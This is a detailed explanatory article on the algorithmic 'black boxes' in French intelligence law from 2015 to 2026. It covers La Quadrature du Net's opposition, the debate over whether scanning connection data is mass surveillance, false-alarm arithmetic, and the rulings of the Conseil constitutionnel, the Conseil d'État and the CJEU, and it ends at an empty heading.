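# La Quadrature du Net and the algorithmic "black boxes" of French intelligence law, 2015–2026

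## What the black boxes are and why La Quadrature du Net opposed them

The French "black boxes" are computer programs that search the connection data on telecom networks for signs of a threat. Connection data show who contacted whom, when, for how long, from where and with what device, but not what people wrote or said. The Intelligence Act of 24 July 2015 created the technique, whose legal basis is article L. 851-3 of the Internal Security Code. At first the intelligence services could use it only to prevent terrorism, but Parliament has since widened it, most recently in a law of 16 August 2026. "Black box" is the critics' name for what officials call "the algorithm".

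La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association founded in 2008, has opposed the technique since the bill appeared. It usually goes to court alongside French Data Network (FDN), a non-profit internet provider, and FFDN, the federation of such providers. The providers are directly affected because the state can impose an algorithm on any operator's network. Félix Tréguer, a researcher and founding member of La Quadrature du Net, also belongs to the Exégètes Amateurs, a volunteer team that works on lawsuits against internet censorship and surveillance.

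### The 2015 Act

President François Hollande announced an intelligence law in July 2014, after a 2013 report by two MPs, Jean-Jacques Urvoas and Patrice Verchère. Ministers sped up work on it after the killings in and around Paris of 7 to 9 January 2015. Prime Minister Manuel Valls and three of his ministers filed the bill, *Projet de loi relatif au renseignement* (Valls, Taubira and colleagues, 2015), on 19 March. They used the accelerated procedure, which allows a joint committee of both chambers to settle a text after a single reading in each. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décisions nos 2015-713 DC et 2015-714 DC du 23 juillet 2015* (2015), the committee met on 16 June and the final votes took place on 23 and 24 June, the last of them 97 days after the bill was filed.

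CNCDH (2015), the state's advisory commission on human rights, objected to the bill's speed and timing. Ministers had adopted it barely two months after the killings and a few days before local elections, but the commission wanted such a serious subject discussed calmly.

The National Assembly passed the bill at first reading on 5 May by 438 votes to 86, with 42 abstentions. The Assemblée nationale's *Articles, amendements et annexes* (2015) shows that most of the Socialist majority and most of the UMP, the main party of the right, voted for it. But the UMP also cast the most votes against, 35 of the 86, compared with the Socialists' ten. Édouard Philippe, who cast one of those 35 votes, became Prime Minister two years later and so gained the power to authorise the algorithms.

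### How the technique worked under the 2015 text

Parliament revised the Act in 2021, through the *Loi no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (Journal officiel, 2021), and has revised it again since, so current descriptions of the procedure do not always match the original. The procedure described below is the original one, from the *Loi no 2015-912 du 24 juillet 2015 relative au renseignement* (Journal officiel, 2015).

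For an intelligence service to use an algorithm, a minister (defence, interior, economy, budget or customs) had to send the Prime Minister a written request giving the purpose, the reasons and the duration. The only purpose allowed for this technique was preventing terrorism.

The request then went to the CNCTR, an independent commission of nine: four members of parliament, four senior judges from the two highest courts, and one telecoms expert. The commission gave an opinion on the request and on the detection parameters, the criteria the program would use to pick out a connection. It had 24 hours if one member handled the file and 72 if a panel did. If it missed the deadline, the procedure continued as though it had answered. The Prime Minister could overrule an unfavourable opinion but had to give reasons. No Prime Minister had done so by the time of the committee hearing recorded in the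 Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* (2021).

The Prime Minister's authorisation fixed the parameters and the "technical scope", roughly which part of which network the program would cover. The first authorisation lasted two months, and renewals could last up to four. To request a renewal, a service had to report how many identifiers the program had flagged and how relevant those alerts had been. The Prime Minister could not use the emergency procedure that allows some other techniques to be authorised without the CNCTR's prior opinion.

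Official accounts usually include two steps that the 2015 article does not. The first is the role of the GIC, the Prime Minister's technical service. Article L. 851-3 obliged operators to put the programs on their networks but did not mention the GIC. Instead, the defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, told MPs on the evening of 15 April 2015 that the GIC would steer the operations and receive the results, so that the intelligence services would never touch the operators' traffic directly (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral*, 2015). The second is the destruction of data that trigger no alert, which the article did not require. It forbade the program to collect anything beyond the data that matched its parameters, so on paper there was nothing to destroy.

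The program was not allowed to identify anyone, so an alert gave the service only an identifier, not a name. To learn who the person was and collect their data, the service needed a second authorisation from the Prime Minister or a delegate, again after an opinion from the CNCTR. It could then work on the data for sixty days, after which the Act required it to destroy them unless serious evidence confirmed a terrorist threat linked to one of the people concerned.

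Here is an invented case. Suppose the services have learned that the people who post a group's execution videos like to check, late at night, that the copies play properly on four particular sites. A minister requests an algorithm that flags any identifier reaching all four within ten minutes between midnight and 4 a.m. The CNCTR gives its opinion and the Prime Minister signs for two months. One night a student in Lille, who is writing a thesis on propaganda, opens two of the four sites. The program examines her connections, finds no match and collects nothing. The next night she opens all four. The program reports the address of her internet connection. The service asks to know whose it is, the CNCTR gives a second opinion, the Prime Minister signs again, and her provider hands over her name and the related data. An analyst works out that she is a student, and after sixty days the service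 must delete the file. (How much of a web address the program may read is a dispute of its own.)

Le Drian gave MPs nearly the same pattern as the one in this story. In his example, the jihadist group Daesh puts a beheading video online, then connects to other sites to check that it has arrived in good quality, and an algorithm picks out the resulting traffic by its hours, places and destinations. Lionel Tardy, a UMP member who had worked in computing, called out to ask whether he would be caught if he watched such a video, but Le Drian went on with his speech.

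To wiretap someone, a service must first designate a target by name or, if it does not know the name, by an identifier or a description. It then asks to intercept that target's correspondence. The 2015 Act also allowed taps on people in the target's circle when there were serious reasons to think that they could supply information, but somebody still has to be under suspicion first. An algorithm looks for a pattern of behaviour in order to identify suspects. It reads no correspondence, but it tests everyone whose traffic crosses the chosen part of the network. Le Drian acknowledged the change, calling it a new logic and the only way to find networks that the services did not yet know about.

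### The name

Mediapart's *Les services de renseignement à la porte du Big Data* (2016) treats "boîte noire" as a journalists' term, but MPs were using it freely by April 2015. Sergio Coronado, a Green MP, said the state would divert all of a hosting company's traffic into a black box, run algorithms with preset parameters over it, and look at what they caught. The phrase literally meant a sealed device on somebody else's network. It also implied a complaint about secrecy, since the algorithm would be classified and, as Coronado put it, nobody would be able to see it.

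The ministers spoke of "automated processing" and "algorithms", and disputed what the name "black boxes" implied. Le Drian denied that anyone would capture or store all the data crossing a network. He insisted that the technique was targeted, at ways of communicating rather than at individuals. Bernard Cazeneuve, the interior minister, called it a lie to say that the technique collected data in bulk or without supervision, and proposed a hashtag, #NiBigNiBrother.

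On secrecy, the two sides were talking about different audiences. The CNCTR had permanent, complete and direct access to the programs and to what they collected, but outsiders could not inspect them. In *Question écrite n° 81131*, a written question to the interior minister, the MP Bompard complained that almost nothing was known about these devices. *Saisine du Conseil constitutionnel* (2015), the draft that opposition MPs later prepared for the constitutional court, made the more damaging point that the impact study the government had to supply with the bill contained nothing on the algorithms.

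In the debate of 15 April, Laure de La Raudière, another UMP member, asked repeatedly where in the network the probes would go and whether they would use deep packet inspection, in which equipment opens each packet of data passing through it. Coronado argued that they would have to, because an internet provider does not otherwise see its customers' browsing data in the clear. Cazeneuve answered that the government would never use the method and that he had already said so the previous November. De La Raudière pointed out that his earlier promise had been about blocking websites, a different operation. Neither minister explained what the probes would do instead, which makes the denial hard to assess.

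### The campaign of spring 2015

La Quadrature du Net (2015) opened its campaign on 1 April, the day the Assembly's law committee took up the bill. It launched a website and asked people to contact their MPs before the floor debate began on 13 April. Its objections went beyond the black boxes. It held that the bill legalised practices the intelligence services were already carrying out unlawfully, set up mass surveillance, lacked adequate checks before interception, and gave citizens no real means of challenging abuse. It also argued that terrorism was being used to justify powers that reached much further. It named the American and British signals agencies, the NSA and GCHQ, as the bill's models.

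La Quadrature du Net and other groups in the Observatoire des Libertés et du Numérique, a coalition on digital freedoms, called a lunchtime demonstration near the Assembly for 13 April. Jiel (2015) publicised it among free-software users in *Manifestation à Paris contre le projet de loi sur le renseignement*. In slides on its year's work, La Quadrature du Net (2015) called the opposition vast and unprecedented, and noted how hard it is to mobilise people against surveillance they cannot see.

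The opposition was broad. On 13 April, the first day of debate, Tardy said he felt less alone, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2015). He cited the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital policy, and the Défenseur des droits, the state's rights ombudsman. Two days later he quoted the Conseil's view that relying on an algorithm was a dubious choice for a society. Judges and lawyers also objected to the bill. Laurence Blisson, secretary general of a magistrates' union, criticised the rushed procedure in an interview with Desbois and Vétois (2016), in *La loi sur le renseignement*, and thought many MPs understood the algorithm poorly. Amnesty International (2015) later sent the constitutional court observations that included a section on the black boxes.

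The argument about effectiveness came from researchers, and de La Raudière and Tardy raised it in the chamber. Banks can detect card fraud automatically because they have thousands of known frauds from which to build a model. Terrorist attacks are too rare for that, and attackers try not to repeat themselves, so any program would flag many innocent people. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that covered 50 million users and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 would produce 500 false suspects. Under the approach Le Drian described, the services would write rules based on methods of communication they had already observed, rather than train a model on past attacks. That weakens the comparison with card fraud, but it does nothing to prevent false alerts, and a rule based on known habits becomes outdated when the habits change, as Le Drian said they often did.

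The hosting companies had more success than any other opponents. Seven of them, including OVH and Gandi, wrote to Valls that black boxes on their networks would drive them into de facto "exile". In Mediapart's *Tech firms threaten to leave France over mass surveillance moves*, they said that 30 to 40 percent of their users were foreign and came precisely because France had no Patriot Act, the American law that had allowed the bulk collection of phone records. On 15 April, with the debate already under way, they met Cazeneuve, Economy Minister Emmanuel Macron and Digital Minister Axelle Lemaire. The Assembly adopted the resulting text that evening. Ikoula (2015), one of the companies, called the consultation late and promised to remain "extremely vigilant".

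The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 437* (2015) required the Prime Minister to specify the technical scope of each algorithm. It barred the program from identifying people or collecting data outside its criteria, and it ruled out the emergency procedure. It also let operators check for themselves that content stayed out of the processing. Most of this wording survived into the Act. Le Drian also announced an expiry date of 31 December 2018, with any renewal to depend on an evaluation. The government justified the amendment by citing its talks with the hosting companies and the competitiveness of their industry, and did not mention the civil liberties groups.

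Privacy critics won one change to the bill's wording. The bill originally referred to lifting the "anonymity" of the data, but the CNIL, the data protection authority, persuaded the law committee that connection data are not anonymous. The committee replaced the phrase with "identification", although the second authorisation is still called the lifting of anonymity.

La Quadrature du Net asked MPs to reject the bill. The nearest equivalent for the black boxes was an amendment to delete them, which MPs from several parties tabled and the Assembly rejected each time. Tardy and Hetzel (2015), in *Amendement no 25*, objected in a few lines that nobody knew what the system would cost or how it would work. Amirshahi, Emmanuelli and colleagues (2015), who belonged to the Socialist majority, argued more fully in *Amendement no 259* that the technique filtered everyone's data without any specific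 reason, that the CNCTR could only advise, that no independent judge was involved, and that the services could keep renewing an algorithm almost permanently because preventing terrorism never ends. Three weeks after the Assembly rejected that amendment, four of the nine Socialists who signed it voted for the bill as a whole.

Once Parliament had passed the law, opponents could turn to the courts. The Conseil constitutionnel can strike down all or part of a statute that breaches the Constitution. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, can annul the decrees that put a statute into effect. It also hears complaints from people who suspect unlawful surveillance, and can cancel an authorisation and order the data destroyed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gives binding answers when national courts ask what EU law requires, but it cannot annul a French law.

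The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2015-713 DC du 23 juillet 2015* (2015) records that the President of the Republic, the president of the Senate and a cross-party group of MPs referred the Act to the Conseil on 25 June. The decision left the algorithm article standing. An association cannot make such a referral and can only send an outside brief. La Quadrature du Net and its allies could bring cases before the Conseil d'État, and on 3 September 2015 La Quadrature, FDN and FFDN announced two legal challenges there. They went on to contest the decrees implementing the Intelligence Act, and those cases eventually brought the black boxes before the CJEU.

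## Whether scanning everyone's connection data is mass surveillance

Surveillance is targeted when it begins with a chosen target, as a wiretap does. Nobody in this dispute claims that the algorithms work that way. According to Jourda's *Avis* (2026) to the Senate's law committee, the CNCTR's annual report for 2024 called them an exception to the principle of targeted and individualised surveillance. But the CNCTR also denied that they amount to mass surveillance, while La Quadrature du Net has said since 2015 that they do. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by "surveillance".

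French Data Network, La Quadrature du Net and Fédération FDN made the fullest early version of the opponents' case in *Amicus curiæ*, an outside brief they sent to the Conseil constitutionnel on 25 June 2015. They argued that an algorithm has to process everyone's traffic data, and that this intrudes on people whom nobody suspects, even if no human looks at the result. They also argued that the algorithm would find too few terrorists to justify the loss of privacy. If all of that is right, the technique is disproportionate and the Conseil should have struck it down.

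### Everyone's data, without suspicion

The associations' argument began with the location of the black boxes, which can scan every communication that passes through an operator's network or a hosting company's servers. The EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 forbids member states to impose on internet intermediaries a general obligation to monitor what they transmit or store. In 2011 and 2012 the CJEU had relied on this ban to reject filters that would have made an internet provider and a social network check all their users' traffic for pirated works. The associations thought that forcing operators to host algorithms amounted to the same kind of general monitoring. The comparison does not settle the law, because a copyright case has much lower stakes than a terrorist plot. It does support the factual claim that black boxes scan everyone's communications, because a filter that looks for a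 few items has to examine all the others too.

Vincent Mazauric, the CNCTR's president, described the algorithms differently to MPs at a closed hearing on 24 September 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 84* (2025), he said that an algorithm cross-references a defined population, "not the whole population", with certain behavioural signals, which he could not describe further. He also denied that the algorithms process immeasurable quantities of data.

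Both accounts could be true, because an algorithm looking for a small group, such as phones that have recently called a particular region, may still have to test every record on the line to find it. The Conseil constitutionnel took the broader view in a June 2025 ruling on web addresses, which Jourda quotes. It said that Parliament had authorised the processing in a general and undifferentiated way, on all the data crossing operators' networks.

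Still, "everyone" may be an overstatement, since an authorisation could apply to only a small part of one network. The authorisations are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the country's traffic the current algorithms cover.

There is less dispute over whether the algorithms process the data of people who aren't under suspicion. The associations cited the CJEU's *Digital Rights Ireland* judgment of 2014, which struck down an EU directive on the storage of connection data, partly because the directive applied even to people with not even an indirect or remote link to serious crime. Officials accept that the algorithms also process such people's data, and regard this as the reason for having them. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a committee of four MPs and four senators with access to classified material, values the technique because it can detect behaviour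 that ordinary surveillance of targets would miss. A tool for finding suspects can't require prior suspicion, but that doesn't show that the state may use it.

The associations proposed a less intrusive method for one of the government's examples, the detection of people who visit sensitive websites. They compared the government's plan to taking a newspaper's subscriber list and then watching all its readers, and wrote that the state could instead ask a site's host for the connection logs. This works only if the authorities know the host and French law applies to it, so it would often produce nothing for a foreign propaganda site. The associations also noted that the law did not oblige hosts to keep logs of who had read what.

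French data protection law forbids decisions that have legal effects on a person and rest solely on automated profiling. The associations also feared that the Prime Minister would lift people's anonymity on the basis of an alert alone. As a fallback, they asked the Conseil to require evidence from another source in each request to do so. That condition would have been hard to meet, since the algorithm exists to find people about whom the services know nothing else. The services do need a commission's opinion and a signed authorisation before they can identify someone after an alert. But Jourda describes this second authorisation mainly as a check on the number of alerts, and as a way to stop a faulty algorithm from opening up large amounts of data. It is therefore useful against large numbers of errors, but offers less protection to one innocent person whose connections happen to fit the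 pattern.

### Someone the program scans and never flags

The bill's defenders said that automated scanning would not be generalised surveillance because only a small proportion of the scanned data would be examined more closely. In reply, the associations cited *S. and Marper*, a 2008 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that merely storing data about someone's private life interferes with their right to privacy, regardless of how the data is later used. They also cited a 2012 ruling in which the Conseil constitutionnel required a justification for collecting, recording, keeping, consulting or passing on personal data.

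Neither passage deals directly with a machine that examines data and then discards them. The associations conceded that modern tools can monitor behaviour in real time without keeping everything for long, but maintained that the scan was still an interference. In a footnote they added that the Act gave the CNCTR access to the data "collected", and that identifying a person after an alert requires having kept the data. This is true, but it proves only that the system keeps the data that match.

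The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement, which had seen the parameters of some of the programs, replied that they consist of a finite series of instructions that people write from the services' operational experience, for narrow uses. The intelligence services can receive only the data behind an alert, through the GIC, and the rest is destroyed immediately. The delegation concluded that the technique is not mass surveillance, because it aims neither to build a lasting database on the whole population nor to learn what large numbers of identifiable people are doing. The CNCTR gives almost the same reason, that the services do not find out what large numbers of identified or identifiable people are doing.

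So for officials, surveillance depends on what the services end up knowing or keeping. For the associations, it begins when the state examines a person's data. (That human beings write the rules matters for errors and for accountability, but it has no bearing on how many people the program scans.)

On her first night, the student in Lille from the invented case above opened two of the four sites, and the program did not flag her. The official definition would not count this as surveillance, because no official learned her name or what she had read. The associations' definition would, because the state compared her reading with a terrorist pattern and she had no way of knowing.

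Two details of her case count against the official account. The program would have had to keep her first visit in memory for up to ten minutes to establish that she had not opened all four sites in that time, and it would have had to do the same for everyone else who had opened one of them. Data cannot be destroyed quite immediately when the program is looking for a pattern that unfolds over time, and a pattern spread over a week would require keeping data for a week. Her data also included an identifier from the start, which is how the service could obtain her name the following night. She was therefore identifiable all along, and was protected by the separation between the GIC and the services and by the deletion of her data.

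The official definition is also too narrow. Suppose a government used an algorithm to find people who read trade union websites, and one day it found none. On this definition nobody would have been under surveillance that day, because the services learned nothing about anyone, even though the state had searched an entire network for union members. The associations' definition, however, is too broad unless it takes purpose into account. Routers process the destination of every packet to deliver it, and spam filters examine every email, but few people would call either surveillance. An airport baggage scanner is perhaps the nearest everyday comparison. It seems natural to say that the airport searched every bag, including those staff didn't open, but odd to say that it spied on every passenger.

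The scan is best understood as a search of everyone whose connection data it analyses. The intrusion is slight for each person it does not flag, but the total grows as the scan covers more of the network. The CJEU took a similar view in 2020, treating automated analysis as an interference in its own right. Whether this is "mass surveillance" depends on whether the phrase means searching everyone or keeping a file on everyone. The algorithms search everyone within their scope but, according to the official account, do not keep a file on each of them.

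The definition used affects the public statistics. Mazauric told MPs that the services had 24,308 people under surveillance in 2024, give or take 10 percent, and presented this as the most important indicator to watch. The figure evidently leaves out people whose data an algorithm has scanned but not flagged, and there is no published count of them.

### False alarms

The associations' argument about the technique's yield relied on an internal note of 30 April 2015 by experts at Inria, France's national institute for computer science research, which had leaked to the press. The experts imagined searching for 60 terrorists in a population of 60 million, using an algorithm with a 1 percent margin of error, which they described as very low by the standards of the day. The algorithm would pick out some 600,000 people, of whom 0.01 percent would be real terrorists.

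The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Let *N* be the population, *n* the number of plotters, *d* the share of plotters the program detects, and *f* the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{share of alerts that are true} = \frac{dn}{dn + f(N-n)}$$

With 60 million people, 60 plotters, 99 percent of them detected and 1 percent of the others flagged, the program gives about 59 true alerts and 600,000 false ones. Roughly one alert in 10,000 is true. Better detection hardly helps, since a program that caught all 60 plotters would add less than one true alert. Almost everything depends on *f*:

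| Share of innocent people flagged | False alerts | True alerts | Chance that an alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 600,000 | 59 | 1 in 10,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 | 59 | 1 in 1,010 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 600 | 59 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 in 2 |

These figures are for a program that tests each person once, but a real one runs continuously. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, it would produce 60 false alerts daily, or about 22,000 a year.

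The 1 percent assumption might be fair for a statistical model that scores everybody for resemblance to a terrorist. But the algorithms that officials describe are narrow rules, and the people who write them can make them as narrow as they like. Suppose that each of four websites draws one person in a thousand on a given night. If the visits were unrelated, the chance of the same person visiting all four would be one in a trillion. In practice, journalists, researchers and curious people go from one such site to the next, so the real rate would be far higher, though it could still be far below 1 percent.

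A narrow rule misses plotters who don't fit its pattern. A rule that flagged one innocent person in ten million would give six false alerts in this population. If it also caught six of the 60 plotters, half of its alerts would be right, which is an excellent result for the analyst, but it would miss the other 54. The Inria calculation is therefore a strong objection to broad profiling but a weak one to narrow rules. For narrow rules, the better question is how many plotters follow the pattern. Inria's experts also raised a version of this point, noting that people who wanted to avoid detection could easily use encryption or anonymity tools.

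Much depends on what the rules contain. The associations reported that Bernard Bajolet, head of the foreign intelligence service, had spoken in 2015 of detecting "clandestine attitudes" such as the use of encryption. They objected that public bodies were recommending encryption to everyone. Encryption would now be useless as the only criterion. According to the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement, 97 percent of messages from mobile phones go through messaging apps, and 60 to 80 percent of those are end-to-end encrypted.

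Indirect evidence suggests that the services are not pursuing hundreds of thousands of alerts. The CNCTR must give an opinion whenever a service wants to lift someone's anonymity, and Mazauric said it had 14 people to handle about 100,000 requests a year for all techniques. Lifting anonymity on 600,000 alerts would mean six times its whole workload. He also told MPs that the commission would turn down an algorithm that was too broad and would doubt the need for one that was too narrow, such as one that produced a single alert every six months.

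No error rate for any French algorithm appears to be public, though the data needed to calculate one should be in the account of past alerts that accompanies each renewal request. Without those figures, neither side can prove its claims about what the algorithms yield. The burden of proof arguably falls on the government, which has the figures.

### The ruling of 23 July 2015

The MPs who referred the Act to the Conseil constitutionnel had also argued that the technique infringed privacy disproportionately, because of the amount of data that could be checked and the weak guarantees on "false positives". The Conseil upheld the article in three paragraphs (58 to 60).

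It relied on nearly every restriction in the original procedure: the limit to terrorism, the CNCTR's opinion on the parameters, the short first authorisation, the requirement to report on alerts when seeking renewal, the limits on what the program could collect, the second authorisation needed to identify anyone, the sixty-day deadline and the ban on using the emergency procedure.

The Conseil added to these the safeguards common to most of the Act's techniques, including an independent commission with effective powers and the right of anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance to go to the Conseil d'État. It also noted that only qualified staff of the operators, or of bodies under the communications minister, could do the physical work on the networks.

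The Conseil asked only whether the infringement of privacy was *manifestly* disproportionate, a test that leaves Parliament a wide margin. Even under this test, it struck down a separate procedure for urgent operations in the same ruling. That procedure would have let agents track phones or intercept correspondence without prior authorisation from the Prime Minister or a prior opinion from the CNCTR. The algorithms were subject to both checks at two separate points.

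The Conseil did not estimate how many innocent people an algorithm might flag, and the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire* (2015), the official explanation of the ruling, repeats the list of safeguards without adding a figure. The Conseil treated false positives as a matter of procedure, with some errors tolerable if a commission reviews the alerts and the data expire. It also did not discuss the e-commerce directive or the ban on decisions by automated profiling, or add the condition that the associations had requested as a fallback. Its reasoning depended on the text it reviewed, and Parliament has since relaxed the first restriction on the Conseil's list, the limit to terrorism.

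### Results since 2017

The services were slow to use their new power. The first algorithm went into service in 2017, two years after the Act. By May 2026 the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement counted eight launches, with six algorithms still running. Two of the eight had started in 2025, and the delegation expected more during 2026. It attributed the low total mainly to the work of designing an algorithm, which it said took about eighteen months and a lot of staff. Several services had told it they were considering algorithms of their own.

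In September 2025, Mazauric said that six black boxes were authorised and five were working. The two counts are compatible if the 2025 launches came late in the year, or if he was using the totals from the previous annual report.

Six programs is a small number, but it doesn't measure how many people they scan, because one algorithm on a major network could test more traffic than five on minor ones.

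There is little evidence of how well the technique works. The government sent Parliament a report on it on 30 June 2020. According to the delegation, the services attributed their limited results in that report partly to the narrow range of data they could analyse, which was an argument for adding web addresses. Six years later, the delegation still found the results uneven from one purpose to another and said that some algorithms had not delivered what the services hoped for. It thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions because the programs take a long time to calibrate and Parliament had recently changed the rules. That reasoning is fair for algorithms aimed at foreign interference, which Parliament did not allow until July 2024, but less persuasive for those aimed at terrorism, which the services have used since 2017.

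The delegation nevertheless saw a "real interest" in the technique. Muriel Jourda, who chaired it, repeated this judgment to the Senate's law committee, so the two assessments are not independent. The members' view carries some weight because they saw classified material that critics have not, but in their public account they name no plot that an algorithm uncovered. According to Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026), the government has also given the chairs of the law and defence committees in both chambers a report on how well the algorithms have detected terrorist threats.

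## Who must approve an algorithm, and what remedy people have

Outsiders cannot see what an algorithm looks for or how often it is wrong, so they have to rely on the bodies that can. Under the 2015 Act, the Prime Minister made the final decision on whether to approve an algorithm, and the CNCTR could only advise. La Quadrature du Net and its allies spent more than five years in court arguing, among other things, that this oversight was too weak.

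### The challenge to the decrees

The associations challenged four decrees implementing the Intelligence Act, because the Conseil d'État can annul a decree if the statute behind it breaches EU law. On 30 November 2015, La Quadrature du Net, FDN and FFDN challenged the decree naming the specialised intelligence services (case 394922) and the one on court procedure in surveillance cases (394925). On 11 March 2016, they challenged the decree on intelligence-gathering techniques (397851). The same day, another association, Igwan.net, challenged the decree that let other government services use some of these techniques (397844).

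The associations also raised constitutional questions about surveillance powers other than the algorithms, including real-time access to connection data (decision 2017-648 QPC of August 2017). In October 2016 (decision 2016-590 QPC), the Conseil constitutionnel struck down a clause that left radio interception outside the Act's ordinary controls, but kept it in force until the end of 2017. In July 2021 (decision 2021-924 QPC), it allowed the intelligence services to share information with one another, but struck down the clause that let other public bodies pass information to them.

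The Conseil d'État first ruled on the decrees on 26 July 2018 and rejected many of the associations' arguments. It held that the algorithms did not breach the e-commerce directive's ban on general monitoring, because they collect only data that might point to terrorism, and only for a limited time. That reasoning addresses the data the program keeps but not the scanning that looks like monitoring.

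The judges found that the EU's 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications applied, since the Act made operators run the algorithms on their networks. So they asked the CJEU whether France could make operators store everyone's connection data, whether it could impose measures that required no extra storage, and whether the authorities had to tell people about the surveillance once doing so could no longer harm an investigation. They did not ask who should approve an algorithm, but the CJEU dealt with that too.

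### What the CJEU required

On 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (C-511/18 and two joined cases) that EU law generally forbids states from making providers store or hand over everyone's traffic and location data indiscriminately (*Press Release No 123/20*, 2020). But the court allowed exceptions for a state that faces a serious threat to national security.

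In a separate part of the judgment, on automated analysis, the court found that the French technique amounted to filtering all the connection data that providers held (paragraph 172). It treated this filtering as an intrusion whatever the authorities later did with the data (173). It called the intrusion particularly serious because the analysis covered everyone who used the networks, including people with no link, even a remote one, to terrorism, and could reveal what they had read online (174).

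The court allows a state to use the technique only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" (177), and only for a strictly limited period (178). A general risk of unrest, even serious unrest, does not count (136). The decision to use the technique must be open to effective review by a court, or by an independent body whose decisions bind the government, to check that the threat exists and that the authorities respect the safeguards (179).

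The criteria must be specific and reliable enough to identify people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect of terrorism, and must not discriminate (180). They cannot rest on religion, political opinions or trade union membership alone (181). Since such programs make mistakes, a human must re-examine each alert before the authorities take any measure against the person. The authorities must also check regularly that the criteria are still reliable and up to date (182), which seems to require a record of false alerts.

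The authorities must publish general information about the analysis but need not individually notify everyone whose data the program scans. If they identify someone after an alert to look more closely, they must notify that person individually as soon as doing so no longer endangers the authorities' work (191).

### The pleading of March 2021

The case then returned to Paris. The associations' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, in *Observations complémentaires*, set out what they thought followed from the judgment. The published version, dated 1 March 2021, still has drafting notes in it, and the text they filed probably differed. (It asks for 4,096 euros in costs, whereas the Conseil d'État recorded a claim for 31,415.)

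The pleading's main objection to the algorithms was that the Act allowed them for "the needs" of preventing terrorism, a diffuse and constant danger rather than an actual threat, and so let the services renew them indefinitely. The Prime Minister had authorised the first algorithm on 12 October 2017, and it was still running in June 2020.

Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh called the CNCTR mostly a spectator in the approval process. The commission could go to the Conseil d'État if the Prime Minister ignored its advice, but the surveillance could start before the judges ruled, and they had no deadline. No independent body supervised how the services used the information they extracted or what they passed to foreign agencies.

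The complaint about remedies had three parts. The Internal Security Code never required anyone to tell people that they had been watched. If someone went to court, the administration could keep classified evidence from them and their lawyer, and the judge could not overrule the classification. People watched under the separate rules on international communications could not go to court at all.

The associations' pleading did not address whether the algorithms' criteria were reliable or whether anyone re-examined the alerts. Those conditions might have been awkward for the government, which had published no error rates, but the associations had never seen the criteria and could hardly have shown that they were unreliable.

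### The decision of 21 April 2021

The Prime Minister's main defence was that the CJEU had exceeded its powers, because the treaties leave national security to the member states. In *French Data Network et autres* (2021), the Conseil d'État refused to examine that claim (point 8). But it held that it would itself set EU law aside if applying it deprived a constitutional requirement, such as the fight against terrorism, of effective guarantees (points 5 to 10). It found no such conflict over the approval of intelligence techniques.

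They found the threat serious enough, citing the attacks of January and November 2015 and the high level of danger since (points 66 and 96). They answered the worry about endless renewal by saying that the CNCTR checks that the threat is real and current when it gives its opinion (point 77). In the part on access to stored data, they also treated every purpose in the Code, including organised crime, as a matter of national security (point 67).

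The Conseil d'État ruled separately on approval for launching an algorithm and approval for identifying people after an alert (point 77). It upheld the launch procedure. Although the CNCTR's opinion did not bind the Prime Minister, the judges thought the commission's power to refer the matter to the Conseil d'État satisfied the requirement of effective review. They rejected the identification procedure because the Prime Minister could lift someone's anonymity without any binding check beforehand.

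The CJEU's wording gives this distinction some support. Paragraph 189 requires *prior* review for the real-time tracking of a suspect, whereas paragraph 179, on automated analysis, does not specify when review must take place. Still, it is odd to give more protection against the identification of one person than against the scanning of a whole network, which the CJEU had called particularly serious. Referral was also optional, and only the CNCTR's president or three of its members could make one. In reviewing real-time tracking, the judges counted the lack of automatic referral as a defect (point 80).

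They also wrote that the Prime Minister authorises identification "after an individual re-examination". The article they were applying, which they quote, requires an authorisation and an opinion but does not mention a re-examination. One may well take place, since somebody has to write the request, but the law did not guarantee it.

The associations lost their argument on notification in 2021 (points 90 and 91). In 2018 the Conseil d'État had accepted that the intelligence provisions did not provide for telling people afterwards, and had held that this did not in itself breach the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021 it found a duty to tell them in the data protection act of 1978. That act exempts state security files from the usual duty to inform people, but only as far as necessary, so the judges concluded that the duty applies again once secrecy is no longer needed. This formally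 reconciles French law with the CJEU's judgment, but the judges did not specify who should send the notice or when anyone should check whether it is safe to send. They also quoted only paragraph 190 of the CJEU's judgment, on real-time collection, and not paragraph 191, on automated analysis.

The judges did not return to the argument about secret evidence, which they had rejected in 2018. They had reasoned then that the specialised panel makes up for what the complainant cannot see, because it sees the whole classified file, can raise any illegality itself and can order the administration to correct it.

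The Conseil d'État partly annulled the decrees of 11 December 2015 and 29 January 2016. It dismissed the challenge to the decree naming the services, because that decree did not apply the disputed provisions, and did not rule on case 394925. The services did not have to delete anything, because the Prime Minister had always followed the CNCTR's advice (point 97). Until Parliament changed the law, the Prime Minister could not lawfully identify people against the CNCTR's advice before the Conseil d'État had ruled (point 98). Each association received 3,000 euros.

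La Quadrature du Net concluded that the Conseil d'État had given mass surveillance lasting approval. The opposing reading is that the judges refused the government's invitation to defy the CJEU and found four French provisions contrary to EU law. The association has the better case on the algorithms, since the scanning continued unchanged. The opposing reading is stronger on the approval requirement, because an unfavourable opinion from the CNCTR could now delay an identification, though nobody could point to a past case in which this would have made a difference.

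### The repair of 2021 and the rules of 2026

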